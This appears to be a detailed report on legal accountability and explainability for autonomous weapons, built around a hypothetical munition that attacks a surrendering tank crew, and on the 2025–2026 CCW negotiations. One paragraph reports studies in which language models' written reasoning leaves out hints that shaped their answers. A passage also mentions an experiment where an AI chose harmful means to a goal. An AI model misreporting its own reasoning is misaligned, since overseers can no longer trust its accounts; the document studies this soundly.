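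The makers' warning about surrender would be important in nearly every case. A clear warning protects the makers against a negligence claim and gives a prosecutor evidence that the commander knew of the risk. If the makers hid the problem, their defence is weaker and the commander's is stronger. The investigator should therefore find out which version of the manual the commander received, not just which version the makers have on file.

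| Legal route | What someone would have to prove | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's own crime | He knew that the munition would kill people who had surrendered, or, in some courts, consciously took that risk | The release order, the manual he received, his training records, and intelligence about surrenders in the 24 square kilometres |
| Command responsibility | A human subordinate committed a crime, and the superior knew or should have known and failed to act | Proof of the subordinate's crime, the chain of command, earlier reports of similar attacks, and any orders or discipline that followed |
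| Developer's crime | A particular person knowingly contributed to a crime connected to an armed conflict, and at the ICC meant to assist it if they were only a helper | Dated software versions, design decisions about surrender, internal messages, and what the makers knew about the buyer |
| State responsibility | The munition belonged to the state's forces, and the attack broke a rule of IHL | Wreckage and serial numbers, the time the flag went up, and a list of other weapons and sensors available that day |
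| Civil claim against the makers | Their lack of care caused the deaths, and the contractor defence does not apply | Test results, the cost of a surrender detector, the specifications the army approved, and every warning the makers gave it |

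## What explanation techniques show, and how people use them

An investigator with both the munition's software and its records could try to work out how it reached the score of 0.94. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have developed many techniques for this. Most give causal explanations, though a language model can also write something that reads like a reason explanation.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. Some methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Others cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the score falls. For the munition, the map might highlight the turret and the warm engine compartment.

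Saliency maps are good at showing when a model relies on the wrong thing. If a map highlighted the snow instead of the animal, the makers of the classifier that confused huskies with wolves would know what had gone wrong. Maps are much less useful for finding something a model doesn't use, because it doesn't use most of any image. A map would leave the flag unhighlighted, along with the grass, the road and the sky.

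The highlighted parts can mislead people too. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that a saliency map does not adequately describe how the model processes the parts it highlights. If the flag hung over the engine compartment, inside the highlighted area, a relative might conclude that the munition had recognised a surrender and attacked anyway, even though the software had registered only warm and cool patches.

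### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. XAI researchers use the same method to divide a model's score among its inputs and so measure how much each input contributed to one output.

Suppose the munition's software uses two features, the vehicle's shape and its heat. It gives a score of 0.10 with neither feature, 0.60 with shape alone, 0.30 with heat alone and 0.94 with both. How much shape adds to the score depends on whether heat is already included, so the method adds the features in every possible order and averages each feature's contribution.

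| Order | Added by shape | Added by heat |
|---|---|---|
| Shape first, then heat | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.94 − 0.60 = 0.34 |
| Heat first, then shape | 0.94 − 0.30 = 0.64 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.27 |

Shape receives 0.57 and heat receives 0.27. These add up to 0.84, the difference between the actual score of 0.94 and the 0.10 that the software gives with neither feature. With 20 features, there would be more than a million combinations to score, so software usually estimates the values.

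The result also depends on what it means to remove a feature. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls the rule for this the "value function" and warns that faithfulness to the model varies significantly with the choice. For example, one could remove heat by pretending that the vehicle was cold, or by filling in the heat that usually goes with that shape. Tanks usually have warm engines, so with the second method shape alone might score 0.80 instead of 0.60. If nothing else changed, shape would receive 0.67 and heat 0.17, although the weapon and the attack were the same.

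Neither rule assigns the white flag any share of the score. The flag was never an input, so the software cannot compare scores with and without it. An explanation that divides the whole 0.84 between shape and heat can therefore describe the score correctly and still leave out the fact that made the attack wrong.

### Counterfactuals and readable models

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. A bank might tell an applicant that she would have received the loan if her income had been £3,000 higher. For the munition, one counterfactual is that it would not have attacked if the engine had been cold, because shape alone scores 0.60, below the firing threshold of 0.85.

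Software that searches for counterfactuals among the munition's inputs will find only changes to shape and heat. But an investigator can also choose a change herself, for instance by editing the flag out of the munition's last image and running the munition's software again. If the score hardly moves, she learns that the flag made almost no difference, which is far more useful than learning about the engine. This method depends on her thinking to test the flag.

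Engineers can also avoid the need for a separate explanation by building a model that people can read. In this simple example, they could write the whole scoring rule as a sum:

- Start with 0.10.
- Add 0.50 if the shape matches.
- Add 0.20 if the heat matches.
- Add another 0.14 if both match.

Anyone can use this rule to calculate the score for any vehicle. A reviewer reading it before the munition entered service would also see that it contains no term for surrender. That is an advantage over a technique that explains one attack at a time, though the reviewer could learn the same thing from a list of what the weapon can detect.

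A readable rule may still depend on software that a reviewer can't interpret. A separate program has to decide whether the shape in an infrared image matches a target, and that program is probably a neural network. The reviewer could then follow the final sum without knowing why the network mistook a tractor for a tank.

### Inside the network

Another approach is to study what a neural network represents internally. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity can be hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a "sparse autoencoder", to represent the first network's activity on each input as a combination of a few patterns from a large set. They hope that each pattern, or feature, will correspond to something recognisable, such as a wheel or a gun barrel. They look at which inputs activate a feature, then strengthen or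 weaken it to see how the output changes.

This could partly make up for what the other techniques miss. An investigator could show the munition's network hundreds of images of white flags and look for a feature that responds to them. If she found one but changing it did not affect the score, the software would be detecting white cloth without using it in the score. If she found none, she would have some evidence that the network did not represent flags, though she might have missed the feature. Even a feature that responded to every white flag would not necessarily be detecting surrender, since it might also respond to laundry.

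A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, or explain the answer afterwards. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, and an officer can ask follow-up questions. But the text is another output of the model, so it may not match the process that produced the recommendation.

### Testing whether explanations are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually does. Engineers do not always include this in the definition of explainability. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares several definitions, which mostly require an explanation to help its audience understand, and proposes also requiring it to be correct.

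*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several ways to test scores such as Shapley values, and they can give different results:

- Remove the features with the highest scores and see how far the output falls.
- Keep only those features and see how much of the output remains.
- Check that the scores add up to the change in output that they are meant to explain.

In the example strike, removing shape lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.30, while removing heat lowers it only to 0.60, so shape should have the higher Shapley value. The Shapley values also add up to the correct total, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because some methods always produce the correct total. Giving 0.42 to each feature, or all 0.84 to heat, would produce the same total.

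Some popular techniques have failed basic tests. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers. The networks could no longer recognise anything, so faithful saliency maps should have changed completely. Some methods produced maps that looked much the same as before and resembled the output of software that only traces edges. Investigators could easily find such a map convincing, because the edges of a tank seem sensible to highlight.

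More recent results are mixed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested Shapley scores for 116 internal features of a network by changing each feature as the network ran and comparing the effect with the feature's score. In the simpler of two set-ups, the correlation was about 0.26 for the size of the effect, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and close to zero for whether the feature pushed the output up or down. A simpler method, which used the weights of a linear model to predict the direction, reached 0.41. An investigator could treat such a Shapley score as a rough clue that a feature mattered, but should not rely on it to tell whether the feature made an attack more likely.

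A language model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models chose "(A)" more often and justified it without mentioning the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for two models that write out their reasoning. When the models used the hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models have replaced both and may do better or worse. But a language model that recommends targets could be using something its written reasoning omits. Its makers would have to test for this by changing the input and checking whether the reasoning changes to match.

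### Do people trust a machine's advice too much?

An explanation also has to reach someone who can use it well. People may rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants (automation bias) or reject its advice despite good evidence for following it (algorithm aversion). The Patriot crews that acted on false classifications in 2003 may be an example of automation bias, and the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who overrode correct data about an airliner, may be an example of algorithm aversion.

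Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each and could not see every feature clearly. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was right.

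How often people changed their answers after advice from an AI depended on their knowledge of AI, their experience with it, and their skill at the task. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

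This suggests that a little knowledge can make people too trusting, but switching is not always a mistake, because the AI was sometimes right. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both of the study's quiz questions about AI correctly, so the drop to 16% at the top of the scale is less certain than the rise before it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The table includes only cases where the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, and only from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the answer.

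| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice from the AI | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow incorrect advice from the AI. They also paid more attention to how well tested the AI was, switching their answers 8.5% of the time when it had completed its testing and 4.6% when it had not. But they rejected correct advice as often as the public did.

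Training may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish this. The cadets volunteered, they took the test in 2025 while the public took it in 2022, and they were better at identifying aircraft in the practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference. They estimated that cadets would follow incorrect advice from the AI 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public.

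These results apply more directly to an officer who approves targets than to the sergeant who watches twelve munitions and has a button to call off attacks. The officer may accept a bad recommendation, the kind of mistake the experiments measured. The sergeant is more likely to err by doing nothing because no alarm has sounded, and the munition has no alarm for surrender. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not test for such omissions. Nobody in either experiment faced enemy fire or knew that a wrong answer would kill someone, so real operators could behave quite differently.

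### Do explanations help people catch errors?

The advice in those experiments came without an explanation of the particular identification. An explanation might help people tell good advice from bad, but researchers have rarely checked. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could identify only 128, or 0.7%, that tested explanations on people. Their search probably missed some, because it looked for particular phrases in titles and abstracts, but they note that even ten times as many would be only 7%. Some of the tests they found were also poor, because researchers asked participants little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable.

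DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021 to help users understand AI systems and trust them to the right degree. Its research teams reported that users preferred systems with explanations, and that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. They also reported that the effort of interpreting an explanation could worsen users' performance.

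There is now more evidence on whether people do better with AI in general. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. In *AutoAnalysis*, a new analysis of generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone in the experiments that made this comparison.

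The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation. This is encouraging, but Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. A higher average can also hide a problem that matters a great deal for weapons. As an invented example, suppose an officer receives 100 recommendations to attack, of which 90 are right and ten are wrong.

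| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted, out of 90 | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 67 | 83 |

Explanations improve the officer's overall record because she accepts more of the good recommendations. But she also approves seven of the ten wrongful attacks the system recommends, instead of three. Few people would call this an improvement if those attacks were on surrendering crews.

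Some evidence suggests that explanations can lead people to trust an AI too much. In an experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants who could explore explanations of an AI's advice felt that they understood it better and trusted it more. They also relied on it too much, partly because of this greater trust and sense of understanding. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. According to earlier research cited in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), people without expertise tended to believe a system even when its explanations were wrong.

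Explanations worked better in other experiments. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites work in which causal explanations helped participants notice that an AI was unreliable. Participants were also more likely to question the AI when a visual explanation conflicted with a written one. If both were wrong in the same way, they could mislead people more than either would alone. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* similarly suggests that explanations help when they make it easy to see how the model's reasoning differs from the person's own.

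These conflicting results may mean that an explanation helps people catch an error when it gives them something they can check. If the software reports that it has identified a rocket launcher on the roof, an officer can look at the roof and see a flagpole. If it reports that shape contributed 0.57 and heat 0.27, she has nothing to compare these numbers with. The numbers are also correct, so even an expert who checked them would find no error, although the crew was surrendering. She would do better with a clear picture, enough time to look at it, and a reminder that the software cannot detect surrender.

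### Can explanations close the responsibility gap?

Some philosophers hope that explainable AI will close the responsibility gap. If nobody is responsible for what an AI system does because nobody could know what it would do, then a technique that supplies this knowledge should make somebody responsible. The philosopher Isaac Taylor argues that existing techniques have significant limits and may not close the gap by themselves. Taylor thinks keeping people responsible may require different techniques in different circumstances, and perhaps new ones.

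The munition example supports this view, because the commander's responsibility depends on what he knew, or should have known, when he released it. A Shapley calculation for the fatal attack would come too late to inform that decision. If he had read a hundred explanations of earlier test attacks, he would probably have predicted that the munition would miss a tank with a cold engine. He might also have noticed that none of them mentioned the crew, but one sentence in the manual would have been a much more reliable way to learn that the munition does not take surrender into account.

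Explanations also cannot close a gap that was not caused by ignorance. In the careful version of the strike, the commander already knew that the munition could not detect surrender, and nobody seemed to deserve blame because everyone had taken reasonable care. A perfect explanation of the score would help him answer the relatives' questions about the software, but it would not make him more blameworthy. The sergeant with three seconds to decide mainly lacks time, and a longer explanation would take up more of it.

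Answering Taylor would require a technique that helps people foresee a weapon's mistakes in situations its makers did not test. Researchers could test such a technique by giving it to some officers and giving others only a plainly written manual, then asking both groups to predict what the weapon would do in 50 new scenes, including several kinds of surrender. If the first group did much better, the explanations would have given them knowledge that matters for responsibility, though they would still need enough control to act on it.

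### Can explanations shift blame away from designers?

The 2022 paper by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues raises a different worry, that explanations could make responsibility harder to assign. Its main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People blame someone partly because of the reasons for which they acted.
2. When a system explains a decision afterwards, people may take the explanation for the system's own reasons.
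3. They may therefore see the system as something that deserves blame.
4. The more they blame the system, the less they notice what its designers did.

Lima and colleagues also worry that counterfactual explanations can make the people affected by a decision seem partly responsible for it. Supporters hope these explanations will give people some control, for example by telling a rejected applicant what to change before applying again, but Lima and colleagues argue that this control is often illusory. In the example strike, a spokesman might say that the munition would not have attacked if the crew had switched off their engine and let it cool. This might be true, but it makes the deaths sound like the crew's fault.

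Designers could take advantage of both effects, because they usually choose which explanation people see. Lima and colleagues prefer models that people can understand from the start, which draw attention to the designers' choices. They also recommend wording explanations so that the system does not sound like an agent. They do not conclude that designers should hide how their systems work.

Part of this argument is a prediction about psychology, and some of the same researchers tested it. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,153 people in total. In the first, 209 participants read about an AI system that rejected a woman's job application. The system gave no explanation, explained that she lacked experience, or explained that it rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the system, its developer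 and the company using it deserved.

The explanation about experience did not significantly change how much people blamed the developer, the company or the system. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company, but not for the system. In the second experiment, 406 people read about a hospital's AI system that failed to prioritise a woman with symptoms of a heart attack. A discriminatory explanation again increased blame for the developer. So, contrary to the blame-shifting argument, an explanation that exposed an obviously bad design choice drew attention to the people who made it.

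These experiments are evidence against the claim that any explanation will protect designers from blame. They are less informative about a company that deliberately chooses its words, because the explanations were single sentences that nobody had written to deflect blame. None of the experiments involved weapons. Lima and colleagues (2023) mention an earlier study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake, so the effect may depend on the situation.

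People sometimes blame machines, with or without an explanation. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user gave an AI system a harmless goal and the system chose harmful means to reach it. Participants blamed the system more than the user. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI system itself.

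Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the system, depending on how the researchers counted, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. The experiment did not compare cases with and without explanations, so it cannot show that explanations cause such shifts. But it suggests that people who are told not to blame the machine will not necessarily blame the company instead.

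A more direct test would give people different but accurate explanations of the same strike. One group could read that the munition attacked because it had identified an armoured vehicle. Another could read that it attacked because its makers had given it no way to detect surrender, the army had accepted this, and the commander had released it where he did. If the first group blamed the makers much less than the second, that would be good evidence for Lima and colleagues' worry and a reason for investigators not to let the makers write the explanation alone.

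## What armed forces and treaty negotiators require

If investigators should not rely solely on a weapon's makers to explain a strike, some rule must require makers and armies to keep records and answer questions. Three kinds of document address this. Treaties bind the states that join them, policies bind a government's own forces until the government changes them, and draft texts bind nobody but may indicate what a future treaty will contain. So far, the word "explainability" appears in policies and drafts but not in any weapons treaty.

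### Binding law: the duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

Suppose a government lawyer reviews the munition from the example strike. It cannot recognise surrender, but that does not necessarily make every use of it unlawful, because an army could use it against uncrewed vehicles. The lawyer could approve it only for that purpose, or on condition that somebody watches each attack and can call it off. She can set sensible conditions only if she knows about the problem, so the duty to review a weapon implies a duty to find out how it behaves, though not clearly a duty to find out why. A test report showing that the munition attacks surrendering crews would be enough, even if nobody could explain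 how the software scores a vehicle.

Article 36 leaves the method of review to each state and does not require the state to publish the result, so the crew's relatives could not use it to obtain the lawyer's report. The article also does not define "new", so it is unclear whether a weapon needs another review after a software update. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapon reviews covers existing weapons if a modification alters how they function. On that reading, an update that changed which vehicles the munition attacks would require another review.

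The United States, Israel, Turkey, India and Pakistan have not joined the Protocol. A state outside it may still review its weapons, as the United States has done for decades under its own policy.

### Policy: the United States and NATO

In February 2020 the US defence department adopted five ethical principles for its AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. If the munition's makers followed this principle, an investigator should be able to find out who decided to leave out surrender detection, and when.

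The department's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, deals specifically with autonomy in weapons. The version of January 2023 requires that:

- the weapon's design lets its commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force;
- realistic tests show that the weapon works as intended;
- trained operators can readily understand the interface and see the system's status;
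- senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces field them.

The directive does not require a person to approve each target. The example munition might satisfy the directive if the commander's choice of area and period counted as appropriate judgement. An understandable interface would help the commander before release, but it would not have helped when the crew raised the flag, because nobody was watching a screen.

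The directive gives the victims of a strike no right to an explanation. The department can revise it without a vote in Congress, so anyone relying on it should check for amendments made after 2023. The January 2026 instruction to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts concerned suppliers' terms, not the directive's rules on testing and review.

NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in October 2021 and kept them when they revised their AI strategy in 2024. One principle is "explainability and traceability", which means that AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent. Another requires clear human responsibility. These are political commitments, and each member decides what "appropriately" means for its own weapons.

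### Draft text: the Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

In 2023 the parties gave a Group of Governmental Experts a mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the group had met formally for 30 days over three years (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). The group worked on a "rolling text", which he revised as delegations commented.

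#### The rolling text of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 was a provisional draft, and no part of it counted as agreed until all of it was. Even its "must" clauses therefore created no new duties.

It is clearest on accountability. States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States must ensure individual accountability and have effective ways to investigate possible violations of the law. To support this, they should give the people using the weapons understandable interfaces, instructions, and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do.

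Under the draft, states should ensure, through testing and training, that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. The draft does not use the words "explainable", "predictable", "reliable" or "traceable". In its *Statement on Box V* (March 2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots still welcomed the measures on interfaces, instructions and training because they would help users understand how a system functions.

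For the example munition, training would matter more than the interface, because a clear screen could show the area, the time remaining and the score without indicating that the software ignores white flags.

#### The ICRC's position

The four missing words were in the draft report that the chair circulated in July 2026. Paragraph 39(c) covered the predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability of a weapon's operation. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, supported the paragraph. The ICRC argued that the paragraph, together with a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, would implement the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

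The ICRC also wanted two rules that the draft did not contain. The first would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. The second would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

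Neither addition would clearly have ruled out the example strike. The munition's target profile covers armoured vehicles, which are military by nature, not people. The ICRC's two rules would greatly reduce the danger to people on foot, but the safety of a crew that surrenders inside a tank would still depend on how carefully the army restricts the weapon.

### The dispute over paragraph 40(c)

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By then the chair had suggested changes to the July draft, and paragraph 39(c) had become 40(c). He had removed "adequately" before "predictable" and "reliable", and added that a weapon's effects, not just its operation, should be predictable.

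Delegations argued over the paragraph on 2 September. The transcript of that day in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) was made with speech-recognition software, and the UN states that such transcripts are not official records. The transcript is a good guide to each delegation's position but may not reproduce the exact words.

#### Whether the words belonged in the text

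Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the four terms. Its delegate pointed out that another paragraph required people to judge, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether using it would be lawful. They can judge this only if the weapon behaves predictably, and their judgement is useful only if the weapon reliably behaves as predicted. Nobody can investigate an attack afterwards, or hold individuals accountable for it, without traceability and explainability.

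Mexico, Spain and Peru also wanted to keep the terms, according to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon. Mexico's delegate thought the terms would provide the understanding needed for meaningful human control and accountability. Ukraine supported predictability and reliability, calling that part of the paragraph "ordinary common sense" because any responsible user wants a weapon to be predictable and reliable.

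The United States objected that international humanitarian law contains no "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system". It was willing to work with some of the terms if the text connected them to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Russia said it still did not know what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how armies would apply them, and offered to help define them. The United Arab Emirates also saw no agreed technical or legal definitions.

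The American objection is correct if it means that no treaty states such a requirement. But a commander who does not know what a weapon will do cannot judge whether using it would cause excessive harm to civilians. As a delegate from Utrecht University put it, predictability is an implicit necessity in the existing rules. This reasoning applies less easily to explainability, because a commander can sometimes predict a weapon's effects from test results without knowing how its software works.

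Positions taken in Geneva also contrast with national policy. "Traceable" is one of the US defence department's five principles, and the NATO principle on explainability and traceability covers the United States and Turkey. A state can follow a practice by choice and still resist a text that might make it an international obligation, so neither government was necessarily inconsistent. The United States drew this distinction about another paragraph, which it said presented good practice on investigations as a legal duty.

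#### How predictable is predictable enough?

Australia wanted to add a qualifier such as "adequately" before the terms. Singapore and Japan supported either "adequately" or "sufficiently", which France had proposed, and the United Kingdom wanted "sufficiently" before "predictable". Turkey warned that without a qualifier the paragraph might seem to demand a guarantee, which nobody can give for a learning system or any other complex system.

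Turkey was right that perfect predictability is impossible, but a reviewer cannot tell from the word "adequately" how much predictability is enough. Australia came closest to an answer when it said a system must be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects within the law.

The example munition would do well on predictability, because its attacks on surrendering crews are foreseeable. The paragraph would therefore have helped only if somebody had used that knowledge to restrict the weapon.

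#### "Explainable" or "traceable"?

The United Kingdom wanted the paragraph's second sentence to require that a system's performance, behaviour and outputs be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. It thought "traceable" could cause confusion. Its delegate said that in technical usage the word generally refers to reconstructing a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, rather than tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. Because this technical meaning is close to explainability, the United Kingdom proposed referring only to explainability, though it would accept the idea of traceability if the text linked the two.

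The two ideas overlap, but if states dropped traceability, an investigator of the example strike might not be able to find out which version of the manual the commander received or who approved a specification without surrender detection. An explanation of the score would not include those facts. The investigator needs records of people's decisions as well as the software's calculations.

#### Utrecht's proposal to keep logs

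A delegate from Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, suggested a way around the dispute. The delegate argued that other paragraphs already covered most of the substance of predictability, reliability and explainability, and that traceability was perhaps the least well covered. The delegate therefore proposed adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations to say that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them recount and review how the weapons functioned.

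The proposed logging provision would have been easier to check than a requirement that a weapon be "traceable", because an inspector can see whether a log exists. But it used the verb "should", so it was only a recommendation. It covered how the weapon functioned, not the choices of its makers, and a log kept only on board the munition might not have survived the attack.

### What the experts adopted

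On the morning of 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft in which the disputed paragraph was again numbered 39(c). He had removed "explainable" but kept "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable". He had also changed the paragraph's opening so that states would no longer have to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and effects, only that these "can be understood". According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that understanding is difficult to ensure.

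This small change could matter a great deal to a commander. If the munition has a clear manual but the commander hasn't read it, people can understand the munition's limits, but he does not. The December version would have given the army a stronger reason to check that he had learned them.

That afternoon the United States said it would prefer to delete 39(c), though it remained willing to work on the concepts. Israel supported deletion and objected especially to "traceable", because it was unclear what standard the word set. According to the United Nations transcript, many states wanted to keep the remaining text, including Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru. Several regretted losing "explainable". Pakistan's delegate said he could not see how anyone would ensure accountability without traceability, and offered to accept qualifiers because nobody was asking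 for absolute predictability.

A delegate from Nottingham University defined all four terms to try to answer the complaint that they were vague. Traceability, for example, would mean recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Explainability would mean understanding these, and the weapon's performance, under foreseeable conditions of use. Russia had asked for definitions the day before, so the proposal might have been a basis for compromise if it had come before the second-last day.

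The group adopted its final report by consensus. The chair gave the date as Friday 4 September, though the talks ran into early Saturday. None of the four words remained in the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

| Version | Predictable | Reliable | Traceable | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | No | No | No | No |
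| Draft report, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chair's suggestions, debated on 2 September | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revised draft, 3 September | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adopted report | No | No | No | No |

The weaker language about understanding stayed in the report. When the chair presented the report the following week, he said its measures for reducing risk rested on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". He and Human Rights Watch were describing the report, so anyone drafting a national rule from it should quote the official document instead.

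The report also characterises autonomous weapons, requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law, and restricts systems that cannot comply. But Human Rights Watch notes that the report no longer mentions design and development or ethical considerations, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. Omitting design and development matters for explanation because the munition's makers left out surrender detection long before any commander saw the weapon.

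#### Reviews and accountability in the final text

The report still provides for legal reviews of weapons. But Russia called the paragraph on modified systems redundant and the United States refused to accept its wording, so the experts left open whether a state should review a munition again after a major software update. France listed reviews of modified systems among the missing elements that needed further work, along with the technical details of testing and how accountability would work in practice.

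Delegations also disagreed about accountability. Turkey accepted that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, but said the law was unsettled on which individual is criminally responsible when a weapon picks its own target. The chair replied that the draft contained terms such as traceability because of this difficulty. The United States wanted time to consider the word "accountable", because some delegates used it to mean "responsible" and others used it to mean holding people to account for breaking a rule. If the crew's relatives want an explanation rather than a prosecution, they would have reason to care which meaning states choose.

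Before the adoption, Turkey read out its understanding of the text, according to the United Nations transcript of the last day. Turkey said that the elements created no new legal obligations and that each state would review weapons according to its existing duties. It added that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. This statement does not bind other states, but an investigator who wanted the munition's software from a foreign manufacturer would find little in the report to support the request.

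### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, where the parties had to decide what to do next. By September, 76 states had supported negotiating a treaty. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, but its decisions required consensus.

On Saturday 21 November the parties gave the experts a mandate to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding its legal force until the drafting is finished, so it may become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. According to Jurist, the parties failed to agree on treaty negotiations because major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed them.

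The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. At the preparatory meeting in September, it had argued that the experts needed several more years to work out how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and when states should review modified systems. It also wanted governments to share information about their practice, because both the technology and that practice were changing quickly.

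Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. In September it had said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. India also preferred further deliberation and did not want new rules to stigmatise the technology or hold back legitimate research.

The states that wanted a treaty, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not settle the remaining disputes, and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

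Existing law already forbids deliberately attacking people who have surrendered, but it does not specify how an army should test for surrender, what it should record, or whom it should inform about a weapon's limits. States that leave these matters to national policy will probably adopt different rules.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the decision a diluted mandate.

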